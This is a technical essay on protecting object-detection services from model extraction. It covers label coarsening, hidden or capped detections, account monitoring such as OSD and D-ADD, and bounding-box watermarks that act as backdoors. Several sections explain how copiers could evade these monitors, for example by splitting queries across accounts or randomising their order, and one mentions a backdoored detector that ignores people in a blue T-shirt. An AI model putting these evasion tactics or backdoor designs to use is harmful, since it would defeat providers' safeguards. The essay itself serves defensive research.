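Replacing "van" with "vehicle" is the only one of these alterations that keeps every object in the response and adds no false information. It may also reduce errors, because a broader label is right even when the detector confuses two classes in the same group. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* reports that 35% of the wrong labels in its 100-class dataset named a class from the right group, such as one kind of tree instead of another. If a detector's mistakes followed this pattern and 90% of its labels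 were right, 93.5% of its broader labels would be right.

The copy cannot learn to distinguish vans from trucks if the responses never do so. But the copier still receives accurate boxes, which are expensive to produce. Li, Xiong and colleagues cite a study in which crowdworkers needed 25.5 seconds to draw each box and another 16.9 seconds to check it. The copier then only has to name what is in each box, and an ordinary image classifier can tell most vans from trucks. Such a classifier would do worse on rare birds or faulty circuit boards, which take expert knowledge to name.

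A milder version would use the broader category only when the detector gives two classes nearly equal scores. Users would lose labels that were unreliable anyway. A copier who uses MEAOD might lose more, because that attack selects images on which the copy is uncertain between classes, and the target may often be uncertain on the same images. However, a copier could still learn the distinction from easy examples, most of which would keep their specific labels.

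Whether customers accept broader categories depends on how they use the labels. A car park that counts free spaces does not need to know which vehicles are vans, nor does software that blurs every person and vehicle in a street photograph. But the service would lose customers who pay for the fine distinctions it wants to keep from a copier, such as a toll operator that charges by vehicle type, a wildlife survey that needs species, a shop that checks which brands are missing from its shelves, or a recycling plant that sorts different plastics.

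## Hiding, adding or capping detections

Withholding a class removes every detection of one kind of object. A service can also hide detections at random, hide only small or low-scoring ones, cut the list off after a fixed number, or add boxes where there is no object. If the service does this secretly, the response doesn't reveal it to the customer, because a response that omits a car looks the same as one for a street with no car.

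### Limits that customers can see

Commercial services already limit the length of their responses, but they mostly let the customer set the limit. Google returns up to ten results by default, and the customer can ask for more. AWS lists 1,000 labels as both the default and the maximum for Rekognition, which keeps the labels with the highest confidence. This limit applies to labels, not boxes, so one "car" label can come with a box for every car in the picture. Customers can also exclude specific labels.

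Rekognition has a separate function for detectors that customers train on their own images. According to AWS's *DetectCustomLabels*, the customer can set a maximum number of results and a minimum confidence. A minimum confidence of 0 returns everything. If the customer sets no minimum, the service uses a threshold that it calculated for each class during training.

Microsoft warns users that the detector in its service generally misses objects that are smaller than 5% of the image or close together. If the 5% refers to area, a square object in an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has to be at least 224 pixels wide to reach that size.

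A cap hinders copying only if the service enforces it, because a copier can otherwise request the longest list and the lowest threshold. Customers who know about an enforced cap can still work around it. If the cap is five and a response contains exactly five detections, they can divide the photograph into quarters and submit each one, though this may cut through some objects. A customer with a few crowded photographs will hardly mind the four extra queries for each, but a copier with 10,000 would need 40,000 more. The copier could avoid this by choosing photographs with fewer objects. If the service omits detections secretly, customers don't know they need a workaround.

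### What a missing box teaches a copy

*Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (Yang, Liang and Carin, 2020) points out that the standard loss for training detectors treats every unlabelled region as background. Suppose the copy gives a region a probability p of containing a car. The loss is −log p if the response has a box there and −log(1 − p) if it does not. At p = 0.9, the loss is 0.11 for a reported car and 2.30 for a hidden one.

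But the copy also sees many similar cars that the service did not hide. If the service hides a share q of them at random, the average loss is

−(1 − q) log p − q log(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = 1 − q. With 20% of cars hidden, the copy should learn to give cars a score of about 0.8 instead of nearly 1, still far above empty road. Real detectors follow this calculation only roughly, because they weight regions unequally and have limited data.

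### How much accuracy a detector loses

Experiments on incomplete annotations support this reasoning, although they did not involve a service or a copier. Wu, Bodla and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection*, removed boxes from the training labels of Pascal VOC, taking the same share from every class but leaving at least one box in each image. They then trained a detector of the Faster R-CNN family in three ways. Ordinary training treated the removed objects as background. A second version ignored the regions around them, which is possible only for someone who knows where they are. The third used Soft Sampling, the researchers' own method. The mAP50 values were:

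| Boxes removed | Ordinary training | Removed objects ignored | Soft Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.813 | – | – |
| 30% | 0.768 | 0.793 | 0.782 |
| 40% | 0.746 | 0.775 | 0.768 |
| 50% | 0.691 | 0.745 | 0.735 |

With 30% of boxes missing, ordinary training produced a detector whose mAP50 was 0.045 lower, a drop of 6%. Slightly less than half of this drop came from having fewer examples, since mAP50 fell by 0.020 even when training ignored the removed objects. The rest came from the detector learning to treat real objects as background. A service that hid 30% of its detections would therefore withhold 30% of the objects from its users to lower a copy's mAP50 by perhaps 6%.

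Wu and colleagues attribute the small loss to the order of the scores. The detector scored labelled objects high, and even unlabelled objects scored fairly high, well above true background. Because mAP depends on this order, it barely changed. The absolute scores did fall, and the gap between the two detectors widened as the researchers raised the confidence threshold. They recommend tuning the threshold for each class when training on incomplete labels, which a copier can also do.

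The detector also did not memorise the omissions. On its own training images, it reached an mAP50 of 0.84 against the complete labels. If it had learned to treat the removed 30% as background, its score should have stayed below about 0.70.

Part of the explanation applies only to two-stage detectors. The first stage of Faster R-CNN proposes regions that may contain an object, and it trains on a small random sample of background positions, such as 128 out of hundreds of thousands. Few of these fall on an unlabelled object. When Wu and colleagues removed 30% of the labels from this stage alone, the results did not change. The second stage, which classifies the proposed regions, is more vulnerable to missing labels because many of those regions do contain objects.

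Soft Sampling gives less weight to background regions far from any labelled box, where unlabelled objects are most likely to be. A region that overlaps no labelled box gets a quarter of its normal weight, while one with an IoU of 0.3 gets about nine tenths. With 50% of boxes missing, this recovered about four fifths of the loss caused by treating unlabelled objects as background.

One-stage detectors, which classify all candidate positions at once, may suffer more. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss*, tested one called RetinaNet on Pascal VOC. Its usual loss concentrates on the regions where the detector disagrees most with the labels, and an unlabelled car is just such a region. They changed the loss so that, if the detector considers a supposed background region more likely to be an object, training treats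 it as one. The mAP50 values were:

| Boxes removed | RetinaNet | RetinaNet, changed loss | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.768 | 0.753 | 0.778 |
| 21% | 0.716 | 0.735 | 0.751 |
| 39% | 0.674 | 0.717 | 0.717 |
| 65% | 0.598 | 0.662 | 0.597 |

With about a fifth of the boxes missing, RetinaNet lost 7% and Faster R-CNN 3%, but with 65% missing the two were equal. Ryoo and colleagues found one-stage detectors more robust than Faster R-CNN when they combined all four kinds of noise, so the two-stage advantage seems limited to missing boxes. The changed loss slightly reduced accuracy on complete labels, but its benefit grew as the labels became sparser.

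Specialised methods tolerate far more missing labels. *S2Teacher* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with only 10% of the objects labelled in DOTA, a set of aerial images, gives nearly the same accuracy as training with all of them labelled.

### Hiding chosen objects

Omissions do more damage when they follow a pattern. *Effect of Annotation Errors on Drone Detection with YOLOv3* compares two ways of removing a quarter of the labels from thermal videos of drones. One removes labels from random frames, and the other removes them from 25 consecutive frames in every 100. The table shows the share of drones the detector found at a threshold of 0.5 and at a threshold that gave the same 2.4 false alarms per minute as the original detector.

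| Labels removed | Found at threshold 0.5 | Found at equal false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 25%, random frames | 94.1% | 97.2% |
| 25%, consecutive frames | 83.2% | 90.8% |
| 50%, consecutive frames | 34.7% | 56.0% |

Lowering the threshold to 0.40 almost cancelled the effect of random omissions. It helped much less with consecutive omissions, because whole stretches of video had no labels and the detector never learned some of the drone's poses.

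A service that receives single photographs can create a pattern by hiding a certain kind of object. Small objects are an obvious choice, since many users do not need them and people often overlook them. When Penquitt and colleagues had experts check the original labels of Cityscapes, COCO and Pascal VOC, 11% to 19% of visible objects were unlabelled, mostly small, partly hidden or crowded ones. Detectors trained on these datasets are still useful, so a copy trained on responses with 20% of detections hidden may be useful too. The missing labels also suggest that a target trained on them already misses many small objects, which leaves the service fewer to hide.

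Hiding low-scoring detections has the same effect as raising the service's confidence threshold. It does little to hinder a copier who uses MEAOD, Li and colleagues' attack, because MEAOD discards low-scoring detections anyway. It most affects users who deliberately set a low threshold and have staff check the doubtful cases. Hiding rare objects has the same drawbacks as withholding a rare class.

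A cap on the number of detections removes the lowest-scoring ones first, which in crowded scenes are often distant or partly covered objects. But the detector still returns boxes for the same kinds of object in emptier scenes, so the copied model can learn to detect them.

### A street scene with ten objects

Suppose a photograph shows ten objects, and the target finds them all without a false detection:

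- four cars, with scores of 0.96, 0.93, 0.91 and 0.79
- a bus, with 0.88
- three pedestrians, with 0.84, 0.72 and 0.52
- a traffic light, with 0.66
- a bicycle, with 0.58

The user and the copier both discard detections that score below 0.5. In the last row of the table, the service hides the car that scored 0.91 and the pedestrian that scored 0.72, adds two false boxes, then cuts the list to five detections.

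| Alteration | User's precision | User's recall | Count error | Copier's training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 correct |
| Hide 20% | 1 | 0.8 | −2 | 8 correct, 2 missing |
| Cap of five | 1 | 0.5 | −5 | 5 correct, 5 missing |
| Add two boxes scored 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 correct |
| Add two boxes scored 0.9 | 0.83 | 1 | +2 | 10 correct, 2 false |
| Hide 20%, add two scored 0.9, cap of five | 0.6 | 0.3 | −5 | 3 correct, 7 missing, 2 false |

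The detector found all three pedestrians, but the cap removes two of them. In the last row, the false boxes also fill two of the five places and push out real objects.

If the service decides separately whether to hide each object, with a 20% chance each time, the number hidden will vary. In scenes with ten objects, it will hide two on average, but none in 11% of scenes and four or more in 12%. A user who checks a few responses may see no fault and later receive a much worse response.

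The false boxes scored 0.2 affect only customers who request every detection, whether users or copiers, because any threshold above 0.2 removes them. To mislead a copier who applies such a threshold, a false box needs a score as high as a real object's, and then it misleads users too.

High-scoring false boxes mainly make a copy overconfident. In the drone study, adding a randomly placed box to a quarter of the training frames raised false alarms from 2.4 to 9.7 per minute at a threshold of 0.5, while the share of drones found hardly changed. Raising the threshold to 0.72 brought false alarms back to 2.4 per minute, and the detector still found 94.1% of the drones. The detector could not learn a consistent false object because random patches of background have little in common. Missing boxes lower a copy's scores and false boxes raise them, so a service that both removes and adds boxes may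 partly cancel its own effect on the copy's threshold.

### Where hidden omissions are unacceptable

Some users act on the absence of a detection. Suppose a factory photographs its welds, and the service finds all ten cracked ones but hides 20% of its detections. On average, two cracked welds pass inspection, and nobody looks at them again because the response was empty. In medical imaging, a hidden detection can send a patient with a tumour home, and an invented one can lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Customers have no reason to check for omissions they don't know about, but if the service documents a cap, they at least know that a response may be incomplete.

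In pedestrian detection, the omissions that best hinder copying are also the most dangerous. If the service hides each pedestrian at random in 20% of video frames, it has only a 0.8% chance of hiding the same person in three successive frames, and tracking software can often bridge a shorter gap. But random omissions hardly affect a copy. If the service instead hides every pedestrian who is partly behind a parked car, the copy may learn to miss such people, but the customer's vehicle will also miss them in frame after frame.

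The operator of a general-purpose service may not know that its images come from a vehicle, a factory or a hospital. The operator could leave safety-critical classes such as "person" unaltered, but that would leave valuable classes open to copying. Li and colleagues suggest that someone copying a driving detector may care mainly about frequent classes such as pedestrians. In their experiments, copies were more accurate when they targeted only the most frequent classes.

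## Choosing whose responses to alter

If a service alters every response, honest customers receive the same errors as copiers, so the errors have to stay small. *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that small errors give classifiers little protection, especially when the copier trains only on class labels. A service can introduce much larger errors if it alters responses only for accounts it suspects of copying. Honest customers then receive these errors only if the service suspects them by mistake.

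The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) recommend this selective approach in a joint advisory on Chinese companies that copy American language models. The main example for object detectors is OSD (Object detector Steal Detection), from 2024. Li, Pu and colleagues present it in *Protecting Object Detection Models From Model Extraction Attack via Feature Space Coverage* as the first defence designed to protect detectors from extraction. Li also led the study of the MEAOD attack.

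### How OSD finds suspicious accounts

Detectors usually return nothing for unfamiliar images, so someone copying a detector needs images that resemble its training data and show as many kinds of object as possible. An honest customer is more likely to send many similar images, such as those from one camera in a car park. OSD therefore measures how much of the variety in the training data an account's queries have covered, and how quickly.

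The service first builds an encoder, a network that converts a picture of an object into a list of numbers. It reuses the target detector's image-analysis layers unchanged and adds a small network trained to give similar objects similar numbers. Each object then corresponds to a point in the feature space.

Next, the service chooses reference points from the training data, called anchor points (unrelated to the anchors that a detector uses in training). It compares each training sample in turn with the anchor points chosen so far, and makes the sample a new anchor point if its similarity to all of them is below a set threshold. Thousands of near-identical cars may therefore produce a single anchor point, while an unusual lorry produces its own. Li, Pu and colleagues used about 20,000 anchor points.

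When a customer sends images, the service encodes the objects in them. An anchor point counts as covered once the account has sent at least one sufficiently similar object. If Cᵢ is 1 for a covered anchor point and 0 for any other, and there are m anchor points, the coverage after n queries and its growth rate are

Cov = (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₘ) / m

v = Cov / n

The account becomes suspicious when v exceeds a threshold. (The published definition of Cᵢ has the 0 and the 1 the wrong way round, evidently by mistake.)

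Suppose a copier's first 1,000 street scenes cover 4,000 of the 20,000 anchor points. Coverage is then 0.2, and the growth rate is 0.0002 per query. If 1,000 photographs from a car park cover only 100 anchor points, the growth rate is 0.000005 per query, which is 40 times lower.

### How OSD confirms a suspicion

Some honest customers also send varied images. A photo agency that labels its whole archive could look just like a copier, so OSD tests suspicious accounts before it blocks them. In its responses to these accounts, it moves the top-left and bottom-right corners of every box above a certain size:

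x′ = x + r·w

y′ = y + s·h

Here w and h are the box's width and height, and r and s are random numbers between −α and α. If α is 0.1, a corner of a box 300 pixels wide can move up to 30 pixels sideways. This mainly affects users who need tight boxes.

Many detectors analyse large and small objects in different parts of the network, so these errors should mostly harm the copy's ability to detect large objects. Li, Pu and colleagues expect a copier who selects images with the copy's help to send fewer large objects as a result. OSD alters the responses to a number of images proportional to how many the account had already sent. It examines only the last 20% of them, because the copier needs time to retrain the copy, and computes

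P = (O′ₗ / O′) / (Oₗ / O)

where O is the number of objects in the account's images before the alteration began, Oₗ is the number of large ones, and O′ and O′ₗ are the same counts for the later images. If P is below a threshold, OSD restricts the account's access. Otherwise it treats the customer as honest.

For example, if 30% of an account's objects were large before the alteration and 21% are large afterwards, P is 0.7. But an honest customer's share of large objects can also fall, perhaps because someone moved the camera further away. Chance can lower P too. If the true share stays at 30% and the later images contain 200 objects, P falls below 0.8 in about 3% of cases.

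A copier might also send more large objects rather than fewer, because MEAOD selects images on which the copy is uncertain, and the copy may place large boxes badly. The test results suggest that the share of large objects usually fell, but Li, Pu and colleagues do not report by how much. They also do not state the value of α or measure how much the moved corners harm honest users, although they acknowledge that there may be some harm. A service that wanted to use OSD would have to find out for itself how large the errors need to be.

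### How many copiers OSD caught

Li, Pu and colleagues tested OSD on detectors for driving scenes, everyday photographs and aerial images, with four detector designs for each. The 12 settings each had eight streams of queries from simulated copiers, who used MEAOD or an older attack called CloudLeak. Each setting also had 20 streams from simulated honest customers, with queries drawn at random from other public datasets. A false-positive rate of 5% in one setting therefore means that OSD wrongly flagged one of the 20 honest customers.

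The published figures are accuracies and false-positive rates. The table converts them into how many of the 8 copiers were caught and how many of the 20 honest customers were accused.

| Target | nuImages (driving) | COCO (everyday) | AI-TOD (aerial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 6 caught, 1 accused | 8 caught, 2 accused | 6 caught, 0 accused |
| YOLOv5 | 8 caught, 1 accused | 8 caught, 0 accused | 7 caught, 0 accused |
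| YOLOv7 | 8 caught, 0 accused | 7 caught, 1 accused | 6 caught, 1 accused |
| Fast R-CNN | 6 caught, 2 accused | 5 caught, 1 accused | 7 caught, 1 accused |

In total, OSD caught 82 of 96 copiers and accused 10 of 240 honest customers. Its accuracy ranged from 0.857 to 1.000, but a method that accused nobody would have an accuracy of 0.714, since 20 of the 28 streams were honest. This version of OSD shortens the encoder's lists of numbers before comparing them. A version that compared the full lists caught 80 copiers and accused 17 honest customers.

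When OSD detected an attempt to copy the target model, the copy's mAP50 was only 0.037 to 0.092, or 7% to 14% of the target's. OSD added 17 to 34 seconds of computing time per 1,000 images, an increase of 10% to 23%.

Without the confirmation stage, OSD would have caught 93 copiers but accused 34 honest customers. If the streams were the same in both tests, confirmation cleared 24 of those customers and let 11 copiers go. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the service does to the accounts it accuses. If it bans them, avoiding 24 wrongful bans probably matters more than catching 11 more copiers. But all 34 honest customers still receive misplaced boxes while the confirmation test runs.

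Li, Pu and colleagues also tried two methods designed for classifiers, in four of the settings. One, which they call OOD detector, looks for images unlike the training data. The other, HODA, examines how difficult an account's images are for the model. The totals, again converted from the published rates, were:

| Method | Copiers caught (of 32) | Honest customers accused (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| OOD detector | 14 | 42 |
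| HODA | 28 | 46 |
| OSD | 30 | 4 |

The out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flagged a larger share of honest customers than of copiers. This makes sense if copiers deliberately choose images that resemble the training data, while honest customers send whatever they need to analyse.

### Copiers who know how OSD works

A copier who knows about OSD can slow the growth of coverage by adding images without objects, or by sending only images of common classes. Li, Pu and colleagues tested OSD against such copiers in the eight driving and everyday settings. OSD's lowest accuracy was 0.714, with a 5% false-positive rate, for the Fast R-CNN detector trained on COCO. If the test used the same numbers of streams as before, OSD accused one honest customer and missed seven of the eight copiers, so it was no more accurate than accusing nobody.

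On the same assumption, OSD missed more than a third of the adaptive copiers across all eight settings, compared with one in eight ordinary ones. (One published accuracy, 0.853, is impossible with 28 streams and is probably a misprint for 0.857.) A copier loses little by sending only common classes if, as Li and colleagues suggest, the rare ones are of little interest.

The formulas suggest two other ways to escape, which Li, Pu and colleagues did not test. One is to send repetitive images, which lower the growth rate because it is an average over all of an account's queries. If the copier in the earlier example had first sent 9,000 photographs from one car park, the same 1,000 street scenes would have produced a growth rate of about 0.00002 instead of 0.0002. The copier would have to pay for 9,000 nearly useless queries, and the service could prevent the trick by measuring coverage over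 recent queries only.

An easier way is for the copier to collect all the images in advance and send them in random order. The share of large objects then stays about the same however badly the copy performs, so the account will usually pass the confirmation stage. The copier can no longer use the copy to select images, but doing so helped only modestly in the MEAOD experiments.

### False accusations among thousands of customers

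A low false-positive rate can still lead to many false accusations, because honest customers greatly outnumber copiers. Suppose a service has 10,000 accounts and 10 of them belong to copiers. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it would accuse about 500 honest customers. Even if it caught all 10 copiers, they would make up only about 2% of the accused accounts.

The confirmation stage would affect even more people. OSD's first stage flagged 34 of 240 honest streams, or 14%. At that rate, about 1,400 honest customers would receive misplaced boxes during the test.

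The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for half of the accused accounts to belong to copiers. The OSD experiments are far too small to measure such a rate. Even a test with no false accusations among 240 honest accounts would show only that the rate was probably below about 1.2%. Showing that it was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 honest accounts with no false accusations. These accounts should also belong to real customers, because random samples from a public dataset may be more or less varied than the images a business sends.

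Rates this low may be achievable for language models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers have fewer than 0.1% false positives. It adds that the classifiers can still block legitimate requests, and that the customer may have to pay for the blocked requests. If the rate refers to individual requests, an honest customer who sends 100,000 could have up to 100 blocked.

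The harm from wrongly suspecting a customer of model extraction depends on how the service responds. A customer whose account is blocked will notice and can appeal, but one who secretly receives false detections may act on them, for instance by approving a cracked weld. The service should therefore require stronger evidence before secretly altering responses than before asking a customer to verify their identity. In the example above, having staff review 500 accounts would take a lot of work but do far less harm than sending 500 customers false results.

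### ADD and D-ADD, the equivalent for classifiers

Mei and colleagues designed ADD (Account-aware Distribution Discrepancy) to detect copying of image classifiers. It assumes that honest customers' images resemble the training data more than copiers' do, since copiers of classifiers often use unrelated or artificial images.

The service stores the mean and the spread of the training images' features for each class. It also keeps a window of each account's latest queries, for example the last 64, and groups them by the class the model predicts. For each class, ADD measures how far the account's features are from those of the training images:

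d = ‖μᵣ − μₐ‖² + tr(Σᵣ + Σₐ − 2(ΣᵣΣₐ)^½)

Here μ is the mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes the spread. The subscript r stands for the training images and a for the account, and tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 for the training images of cats, and a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2 for the account's supposed cats, the distance is (7 − 5)² + (2 − 1)² = 5.

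The account's score is the average distance over the classes in the window, weighted by the number of queries in each class. If the window contains 12 queries classified as cats, with a distance of 5, and 4 classified as dogs, with a distance of 1, the score is 4. D-ADD, the complete defence, returns a random label whenever the score exceeds a limit. The window starts full of training images so that a new customer does not look suspicious.

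In Mei and colleagues' tests, D-ADD cut the accuracy of a copy of a 100-class model from 49.3% to 5.2%. The original model's accuracy on ordinary test images fell by only 0.09 percentage points.

Detection was harder when honest customers' images came from a different source than the training data. Mei and colleagues tested a model that reads handwritten digits, using digits from another collection as the honest queries. When they set the limit so that ADD accepted 95% of these, it also accepted 8% to 14% of the copier's queries. The extended version of ADD moves each image's features towards the typical features of the classes to which the model assigns high probability. Mei and colleagues report that this lowered the share of copier queries accepted to between 2% and 6%. In a similar test with small photographs, however, the share was higher with the adjustment, at 3% to 6%, than in the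 original study, at 1% to 2%.

A copier can also mix images that resemble the training data with unrelated ones. Mei and colleagues gave a copier of a ten-class model 5,000 similar images and ten times as many unrelated ones. The copy was 25.9% accurate with the defence and 89.3% accurate without it. A copy trained on the 5,000 similar images alone reached 70.8%, so adding unrelated images hurt the copier when the defence was in place. But the result also implies that a copier with enough similar images should send only those, because ADD would misclassify them as honest queries.

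People who copy detectors are often in that position, since public street scenes resemble a driving detector's training data. ADD would therefore probably work poorly for detectors, for much the same reason as OOD detector did. A service could still identify suspicious accounts as OSD does and treat them as D-ADD does, for example by returning random classes and badly misplaced boxes. There seems to be no published test of this combination, and the heavier alterations would make false accusations more harmful.

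### Copiers with several accounts

OSD and ADD both judge each account separately. Li, Pu and colleagues acknowledge that a copier with several accounts might escape OSD. The copier could sort the images by subject and send buses from one account, cyclists from another and night scenes from a third. Each account would then cover only a small part of the feature space, as an honest customer with a narrow interest would.

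Mei and colleagues argue that escaping D-ADD by splitting queries among accounts would take thousands of accounts, because the attacks they consider need millions of queries. Copying a detector takes far fewer queries. If each account could send 64 before D-ADD reacted, 157 accounts would be enough for the 10,000 queries that MEAOD uses.

In *FlowGuard*, Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) measured how spreading queries across accounts affects the detection of attacks on an image classifier. PRADA, an older method, checks whether the distances between an account's queries follow a normal distribution. It detected 84% of one attack's queries when they all came from a single account and none when 100 accounts shared them. The test had only 200 attack queries, so each of the 100 accounts sent two, far too few to show any statistical pattern. FDINet, a method designed for cooperating accounts,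 wrongly flagged 53% of honest queries.

FlowGuard estimates how likely each image would be among legitimate ones, without considering which account sent it. It flagged at least 96% of the queries in both attacks, but also 17% of legitimate queries. Both attacks used artificial images generated without any real photographs. An attacker who sends real photographs, or realistic images from a modern image generator, would be much harder to detect this way.

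Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns to copy language models that together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account. New accounts replaced the ones that Anthropic banned, and one network mixed its copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing revealed some of the accounts. An object-detection service could look for the same signs and calculate OSD's coverage for the linked accounts as a group.

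If the service cannot link accounts in this way, it has to look for groups of accounts with related queries. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested this on real chatbot conversations, to which it added 50 simulated copier accounts. Methods that judged each account separately caught almost none of the copying. Methods that compared groups of accounts detected it in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks without copying. When half of each copier account's queries were ordinary, only one of the three main methods still worked, detecting the copying in 50% to 96% of weeks.

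These results probably overstate what a real service could achieve, because copiers made up 14% to 50% of the monitored accounts. Khilar found no method that was both sensitive and reliable when copiers made up 2.5% of accounts or less. Their share is only 0.1% in the earlier example of 10 copier accounts among 10,000. A copier could also increase its queries gradually, so that the monitoring system came to treat the higher volume as normal. This cut the best method's detection rate from 98% to 32%.

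Khilar also simulated an active test similar to OSD's confirmation stage. The service slows down a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checks whether other accounts take over the work. The test caught every simulated copier who shifted work this way, but it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time. The main group methods flagged honest customers who ran a public set of mathematics questions from ten accounts in 87% to 100% of weeks. Khilar therefore recommends that people review each alarm before the service acts on it. An object detector's equivalent customer would be a company that compares several detection services on a public dataset before buying one. Its images would be as varied as a copier's, and if the service secretly altered its responses, the company would conclude that the detector was inaccurate and buy from a competitor.

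## Watermarking copies through a few altered boxes

Bounding-box watermarking, which Koda and Morikawa presented at the machine-learning conference ECML PKDD in 2025, makes the same small alteration for every customer, so the service does not have to identify suspected copiers. The service enlarges the boxes of one narrow group of objects, such as compact cars, and a copy trained on its responses learns to draw those boxes too large. This hardly weakens the copy, but the owner can recognise it later by sending it images and checking whether its boxes are too large for that group alone. Spreading the queries over many accounts does not help the copier, because every account receives the same enlarged boxes.

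### Why enlarged boxes and not false labels

The watermark is a kind of backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a network shows only when an image contains a certain trigger. Researchers had already built backdoors into detectors, mostly to demonstrate attacks. One such detector fails to report anyone wearing a particular blue T-shirt.

Koda and Morikawa argue that a service cannot use these designs as watermarks. Many add a visible patch to the training images, but a copier already has the original images and would train on those. Others swap labels or erase boxes, which a copier can notice by looking at the responses. Honest customers would also get these wrong answers, because the service cannot reliably tell them from copiers. By contrast, a box enlarged by 5% still surrounds its object, and its IoU with the original is about 0.91.

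Swapping similar classes, such as van and truck, would be harder to notice, but Koda and Morikawa did not test such a watermark. It would still give honest customers wrong labels, while many can tolerate a box that is 5% too large.

### Choosing which objects to alter

The owner crops every object out of the target detector's training images. An existing image network, EfficientNet-B4, turns each crop into a point in a feature space where similar objects lie close together, much as OSD's encoder does. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then groups points that lie within a distance ε of each other. When ε is tiny, each object forms its own group. The owner raises ε in small steps until the largest group contains roughly the intended share of all objects. For Pascal VOC, a 2% share of the 7,844 training objects would be 157, and the search stopped at a group of 162.

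When a customer sends an image, the service runs the detector, crops each detected object and computes its features. If they lie within ε of any object in the chosen group, the object is a trigger object. The service then multiplies the width and height of its box by a factor δ and leaves the centre in place:

w′ = δw and h′ = δh

A δ of 1.05 makes the box 5% wider and taller. The method adds one run of the feature network for every detected object.

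Koda and Morikawa want the group to be as compact as possible for two reasons. A copy can learn a behaviour more easily if the objects that trigger it look alike, and a narrow group makes it harder for a copier to collect the accurately labelled examples needed to train the behaviour away.

However, a compact group can disadvantage some customers. The 2% is an average over the training data, so a customer monitoring a car park full of compact cars could receive an enlarged box for almost every vehicle. A service should check how the trigger objects are distributed among its customers, and perhaps avoid a group that includes everything one customer needs to detect.

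### The suspiciousness score

To test a suspect model, the owner needs a set of images that show both trigger objects and other objects. The images need no labels. The owner runs them through the target and the suspect, and keeps each object to which both assign the same class and boxes with an IoU above 0.7. For every such object, the owner divides the area of the suspect's box by the area of the target's:

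d = (w_g / w_f) × (h_g / h_f)

Here f stands for the target and g for the suspect. The target's boxes must be the unaltered ones, or the enlargement would cancel out. (If the service shrinks boxes instead, the owner uses the inverse of d.) The suspiciousness score is

S = (average d of the trigger objects) / (average d of the other objects)

Suppose compact cars are the trigger objects and the two models return these boxes, in pixels:

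| Object | Target's box | Suspect's box | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact car | 100 × 50 | 106 × 52 | 1.102 |
| Compact car | 80 × 40 | 83 × 42 | 1.089 |
| Dog | 60 × 60 | 61 × 60 | 1.017 |
| Chair | 50 × 90 | 50 × 89 | 0.989 |
| Bus | 200 × 100 | 202 × 101 | 1.020 |

The average is 1.096 for the compact cars and 1.009 for the rest, so their ratio, S, is 1.09. A model that sizes boxes for compact cars the same way as other boxes should score about 1. Drawing every box 5% too wide and tall does not change S, because both averages rise by the same factor. This error alone therefore does not make a suspect model look like a copy, and a copier cannot hide the watermark by rescaling all of the copy's boxes.

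The IoU limit of 0.7 can exclude evidence of a strong watermark. Enlarging a box by 20% lowers its IoU with the original to 0.69, so if a copy learned this enlargement perfectly, the limit would exclude the boxes that best reveal the copying. In one Pascal VOC experiment, the average number of matched trigger objects fell from 311 without alteration to 284 with a 20% enlargement, which was still enough for the watermark test to work. In an experiment with 10% enlargement, Koda and Morikawa found that limits from 0.5 to 0.9 made no difference.

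### How well the score separated copies from other models

Koda and Morikawa tested the watermark on Pascal VOC, traffic signs and COCO minitrain, a small subset of COCO. On each dataset they tried 18 configurations, resizing the boxes of 1%, 2% or 3% of objects by one of six amounts, from 20% smaller to 20% larger. For each configuration, they compared 30 copies trained on the altered responses with 30 independent models, which had the same design and training images but learned from true labels. The models in each group differed only in their random starting values.

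The paper reports the result as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen independent model. It is 100% if every copy scores higher than every independent model, and 50% if the score is no better than chance. With 30 copies and 30 independent models, there are 900 pairs to compare. In the table of results, the percentage after each dataset's name is the share of objects altered.

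| Change in box size | VOC, 1% | VOC, 2% | VOC, 3% | Signs, 1% | Signs, 2% | Signs, 3% | COCO, 1% | COCO, 2% | COCO, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% smaller | 91.56 | 100 | 100 | 93.44 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% smaller | 78.67 | 100 | 100 | 92.56 | 92.78 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5% smaller | 63.22 | 100 | 100 | 94.11 | 93.56 | 96.67 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No change | 30.56 | 7.78 | 30.56 | 12.11 | 35.78 | 38.11 | 12.89 | 6.78 | 86.44 |
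| 5% larger | 43.44 | 100 | 100 | 20.11 | 71.78 | 90.89 | 54.22 | 94.67 | 100 |
| 10% larger | 51.67 | 100 | 100 | 52.11 | 94.56 | 99.89 | 98.11 | 100 | 100 |
| 20% larger | 66.67 | 100 | 100 | 95.11 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Enlarging 2% of objects by 5% separated the two groups completely on Pascal VOC. The same setting gave 94.67% on COCO minitrain and only 71.78% on traffic signs. The separation was complete in 32 of the 54 configurations across the three datasets.

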